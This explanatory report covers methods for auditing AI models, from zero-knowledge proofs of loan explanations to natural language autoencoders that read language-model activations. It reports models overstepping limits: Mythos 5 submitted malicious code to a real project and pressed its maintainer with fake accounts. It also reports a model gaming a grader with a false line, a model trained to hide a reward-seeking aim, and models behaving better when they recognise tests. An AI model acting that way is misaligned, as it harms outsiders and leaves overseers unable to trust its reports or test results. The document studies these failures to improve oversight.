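The bank first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that it calculates from the model's internal numbers. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the bank can't later claim that it committed to a different model. The bank can also commit to the explanation method's settings, or publish them.

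Each applicant then gets a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which is data showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret numbers. The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitment. If the proof passes, the bank computed the explanation with the committed model and the agreed method, except with negligible probability.

Yadav and colleagues use LIME, which fits a simple model to randomly generated cases similar to the applicant's. A bank that controlled the randomness could regenerate the cases until it liked the explanation, so the bank and the applicant each supply a random number, and the system generates the cases from the sum. Fitting the simple model inside a proof would be very slow, so the system only verifies that the bank's solution is the best one, which takes less work than finding it.

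Yadav and colleagues tested the system on neural networks and random forests, using three standard data sets. For the neural networks and standard LIME, the bank's computer took at most 1.5 minutes to produce a proof. The proof was 13 kilobytes, and the applicant's software checked it in 0.12 seconds. That seems practical for a loan decision, though much larger models would presumably take longer.

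The proof establishes that the bank followed the procedure, but not that the explanation is informative, the model is lawful, or the applicant's data are correct. For example, LIME can be uninformative for an applicant who was never close to approval, because the model rejects every artificial case near the applicant's own. Yadav and colleagues therefore also tried a version that first finds a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model's behaviour there.

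The proof also does not remove the ambiguity that Bordt and colleagues describe. It stops a bank from picking a different explanation method for each awkward applicant, but before committing to a method, the bank could still choose one that suits it in general. A regulator could prevent that by choosing the method and its settings for all banks.

### How much access is enough?

Auditors usually ask for more access to a model, and companies refuse because they want to protect trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues measured how much access helps an auditor compared with two other resources, more queries and more computing power. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of each resource the networks had. Two of their three tasks concern simple prediction models, and the third concerns lies in language models' output.

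In the first task, the simulated auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, which could be at most 1. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had plenty of computing power. More computing power reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

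A gap in approval rates between groups is a fact about the model's outputs, so the main difficulty in measuring it is seeing enough of them. If a lender approves about half of each group, an estimate of the gap from 50 applicants per group has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so even a lender with no gap could easily appear to have one. With 5,000 per group, the standard error is one point. An auditor who suspects unequal outcomes should ask for records of more decisions before she asks for explanations or the model's internal numbers.

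The second task was to detect a developer who answers a query with the model's response to another case. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50, no matter how many queries or how much computing power she had. The false answers were plausible, and a bare "yes" doesn't show which case it belongs to. On average, seeing the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08. The layer of the network closest to the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input added 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the layer closest to the input retains information about the original case that later layers lose.

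In this task, more queries helped up to about 100 per model, mostly when the auditor could see inside the model. More computing power rarely helped. An auditor without such access would have to rely on something else, such as private knowledge of the right answers.

The exact figures won't carry over to a real bank, because the models in these two tasks had five inputs and learned from artificial data, and the simulated auditors practised on more than a thousand models for which they knew the truth. Goyal and colleagues note that a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources. But the contrast between the tasks is large and has a clear reason, so it is useful in negotiations. An auditor who wants to measure unequal outcomes can accept a larger set of decisions if the lender refuses to open its model, but more answers of the same kind won't help if she suspects that the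 lender is giving her false ones.

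## Can large language models be justified in the same way?

A loan model turns a few named facts into one number. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text can be a request for a recipe, a patient's history or the log of a computer network that the model has been exploring for hours.

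The tools for tables don't transfer easily to text, because a token doesn't have a fixed meaning the way a column such as income does. Researchers can score each token's importance, but the scores leave out how tokens interact. Sun gives the example of a model that checks a claim against evidence. The scores might mark "Rodney" and "California" as important without showing that the model matched the name in the claim to the same name in the evidence.

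Expert knowledge also covers less of what a large language model does. Five clinicians could list what ought to lower survival in prostate cancer because the model they were checking did only one thing. Doctors can check a chatbot's medical answers in a similar way, but nobody has a theory of everything people might ask it to do. Developers and auditors can instead describe how the model should behave, such as by requiring it to stay within its assigned task and not deceive its users. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses such a standard. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

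An analyst can test a loan model at every income level, but can test a language model in only a tiny share of the situations where it might act. Explanations would therefore be especially valuable if they helped people predict how the model would behave in untested situations. The model can write an explanation of its own answer, or researchers can develop one by studying the numbers the network computes.

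### The model's own account

A model's account of its own answer can be used as evidence only if researchers have a way to test whether the account is faithful. Many earlier tests put a misleading hint in the question and checked whether the explanation mentioned the hint's influence. Newer models are rarely misled by such hints, so these tests have little to detect. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its published report on the model, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

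In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) quote that passage and propose a test based on prediction. For example, a language model reads a real patient's symptoms from a public data set, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then choose another real case that differs from the first in at most two features. A second language model, the observer, predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If the explanation reveals how the first model decides, the observer should predict more accurately after seeing it.

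The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, with five observers. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11% to 36.5%.

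Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whoever wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The other four families also did better with their own, by 1.7 to 3.0 points. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The advantage is consistent but small, since roughly nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from another model with access only to the case and the answer.

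Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The average gain was 6% on such dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes cases.

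Misleading explanations were mostly not linked to protected traits, which is mildly reassuring for an auditor looking for discrimination. When models predicted people's incomes, for instance, the observers were misled more often if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race or sex. Mayne and colleagues think this happened because the models had trouble describing how they used complicated features, not because they were hiding a bias.

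These are averages over short yes-or-no questions in which the models had no obvious incentive to misreport. An auditor needs a stronger guarantee to rule out rare but serious misconduct, as Mayne and colleagues acknowledge.

### When judgement and conduct differ

An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows that a model's stated judgement can be a poor predictor of its conduct. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning,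 it called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The researchers replayed the incident with simulated tools. During long tasks, software condenses a model's earlier work into a summary from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and unconnected to the exercise, and let Mythos 5 continue the task. Separately, they gave it the same edited summary and asked whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

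With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every observed replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. An auditor who had only asked for the model's view of the attack would have got a correct answer, but wrongly concluded from it that the model would not attack.

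Of the six other models in this experiment, all but Anthropic's Opus 5.5 often attacked under conditions in which they answered that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

The result doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues. In their test, a model explained its answer to a short question, whereas in the replays a model judged an action in one conversation and acted in another, partway through a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they don't have enough detail about the training to test this. If they are right, interviewing a model is a poor way to find out how it will behave as an agent,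 working through a task on its own.

The model's reasons were often bad as well. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning". Since the maintainer was real, we should expect most bad arguments to support the false conclusion anyway, so their one-sidedness is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable models from the same company did.

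### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers who don't want to rely on a model's own account can look at its activations. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, and later layers use this list to continue the text. The list is unreadable, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) tries to translate it into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method, which they developed at Anthropic. It works in four steps:

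1. Record the activation at one token and one layer of the model under study.
2. Feed it to the verbaliser, a copy of the model, which writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. Give only this description to the reconstructor, another copy of the model, which tries to produce the original list of numbers.
4. Compare the two lists, reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a close match, and adjust the reconstructor to make its next match closer.

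The developers repeat this for a large number of activations. They measure success as

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean scores 0. If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the NLA's error is 3, the score is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

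This score doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In early experiments, some NLAs began producing garbled text while their scores went up. The developers therefore first train both parts on ordinary summaries of the text that precedes each token, then penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from that style.

Researchers can use the descriptions to form explanations, which they then test in other ways. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description already included "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model no longer used "rabbit" as the rhyme, and most often ended with "mouse" or "house".

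But the descriptions also contain invented details. For a text on Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred over several tokens was more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses and look for recurring themes in them. They could measure errors only in claims about the input text, which they could check against the text itself. Nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's internal processing is true.

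### Does a good reconstruction mean a true description?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score is the wrong test because a description can identify an activation correctly and still be wrong about its role. They imagine a description with two parts: the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the first part alone. If someone replaced the second part, which describes what the activation does, with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

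They contrast this with an intervention from earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues. The researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found an internal pattern that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with a pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the original pattern had not represented Texas, the answer would probably not have changed in this way.

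Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that they would expect this pattern if the score rewarded closeness to the right subject rather than truth. They add that pressure towards truth should have reduced the share of false claims during training, but the share stayed about the same.

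The objection is a convincing criticism of the score, but it is weaker against the rabbit experiment, where the researchers intervened and saw the rhyme change. Šekrst and Geld accept that result but credit the intervention rather than the reconstruction. Their most serious point concerns hidden aims and unspoken beliefs, which auditors would most like NLAs to reveal and which are also the hardest to check independently.

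Later experiments support some of these doubts. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) used an artificial setting in which the researchers knew the truth about every activation. It found that verbalisers and reconstructors trained together consistently came to depend on false wording as a kind of private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had seen little sign of hidden codes in their own NLAs. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely lowered the score. The two findings may be compatible, since a false statement stays false in translation and could still serve as a code. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more and more unsupported details. It proposes a different training method that keeps most of the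 benefit and slows the growth of invented content.

### Audits with a planted fault

One independent check is to plant a fault in a model and see whether auditors can find it, as Adebayo and colleagues did with image classifiers. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this with a language model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained the model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and to conceal this. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training.

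They first trained it on invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and lower scores to responses that advised people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases. Four teams that didn't know the hidden aim then investigated the model. The three that could examine its internals and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only send it queries, did not. Goyal and colleagues cite this contrast when discussing how much access auditors need.

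The contribution of interpretability was hard to separate from that of the training data. The teams with full access could use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation down into a few patterns from a large dictionary. People then label each pattern by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. Bricken and colleagues later had automated auditors repeat the investigation. The auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. The tool may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

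Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026 with an NLA trained only on general text. They used an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because that model had no information about the original experiment. To succeed, the agent had to establish in its report that the audited model had learned that its odd habits were documented biases of reward models. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases.

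| What the agent could use | Result |
|---|---|
| Conversation and the NLA, without training data | Could identify the hidden aim |
| All the training data | The NLA raised the success rate |
| Only the initial training text, which contained the invented documents | Searching the text worked well, and the NLA added nothing |
| A sparse autoencoder trained on general text | No reliable benefit with or without training data |

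This is the best evidence so far that reading a model's internals can reveal a hidden aim when the auditor has no access to the training data. The NLA helped the agents connect an odd habit with its cause, but it didn't help them find significantly more odd habits.

However, a real audit would be harder in at least two ways. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work on this model had located a pattern for reward-model bias there. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer included individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who doesn't know what she is looking for wouldn't know which layer to choose. The invented documents also supplied a name for the model's aim, but a fault that arises by accident may have no name for a description to include.

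Auditors also need tools that keep working when a developer adjusts a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried NLAs on lightly retrained versions of four models. They could reuse the NLAs without retraining them, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model. The NLAs could often reveal the purpose of the additional training.

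Lies are another kind of fault that researchers can know about in advance. In the third task of their study of auditing resources, Goyal and colleagues trained simulated auditors to recognise lies by four language models. Access to one hidden layer helped a lot, while more examples and computing power helped only modestly. On kinds of lies the auditors hadn't trained on, access to more layers didn't always improve the results.

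### Evidence before a release

Anthropic has used NLAs in audits before releasing models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of that model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. With these examples, the researchers could explain the behavior without having to trust the NLA.

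In another test, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. An auditor would want to know whether it had set out to deceive the user. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict but not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how internal patterns influence an output, confirmed the early calculation, but the evidence that the model hadn't planned to deceive came only from the NLA.

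The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a less reassuring case, in which the model had to complete a training task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning. The false line is evidence of misconduct even without the NLA, whose descriptions add a possible motive.

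### When a model recognises a test

Language models can often detect when they are being tested. If they behave better as a result, their test results are weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as showing awareness of being tested if the NLA's description of any of those tokens mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses met this criterion. In seven of those ten, the model's written text never mentioned being tested. Only 2 of 50 responses from ordinary coding work met the criterion, and both came from conversations about designing tests. Measured awareness also fell when the researchers made test questions more realistic.

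This doesn't show how strongly the model believed it was in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say a rate of 20% doesn't mean a 20% belief, and recommend using the measure only for comparisons. Šekrst and Geld point out that the internal state might instead represent another difference between tests and real use, such as artificial wording. To learn whether the state affects behavior, researchers would have to suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse.

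Järviniemi and colleagues ran into the same problem when they extended their investigation to 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%. But the later models also considered far more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the drop is due to better conduct and how much to better recognition of tests.

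An invented example shows how much it can matter whether a model recognises a test. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound model never attacks outsiders, while a faulty one attacks them in 60% of the exercises it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests.

| Share of tests the faulty model recognises | Chance that it passes one test | Confidence that a model is sound after it passes |
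|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 71% |
| 90% | 94% | 52% |

Running many tests could still expose the fault if the model recognised each one independently, because its chance of passing 100 in a row would be 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. But if all the tests share a feature that reveals they are tests, the model can recognise every one, and running more doesn't help. UK AISI also found that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but it can't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

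Failures are also harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of the simulated exercises, but in 89% of runs its reasoning included the correct conclusion that its tools' results were fabricated. It might therefore be more careful with real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of a fault. In the July incident, Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated, but they were real.
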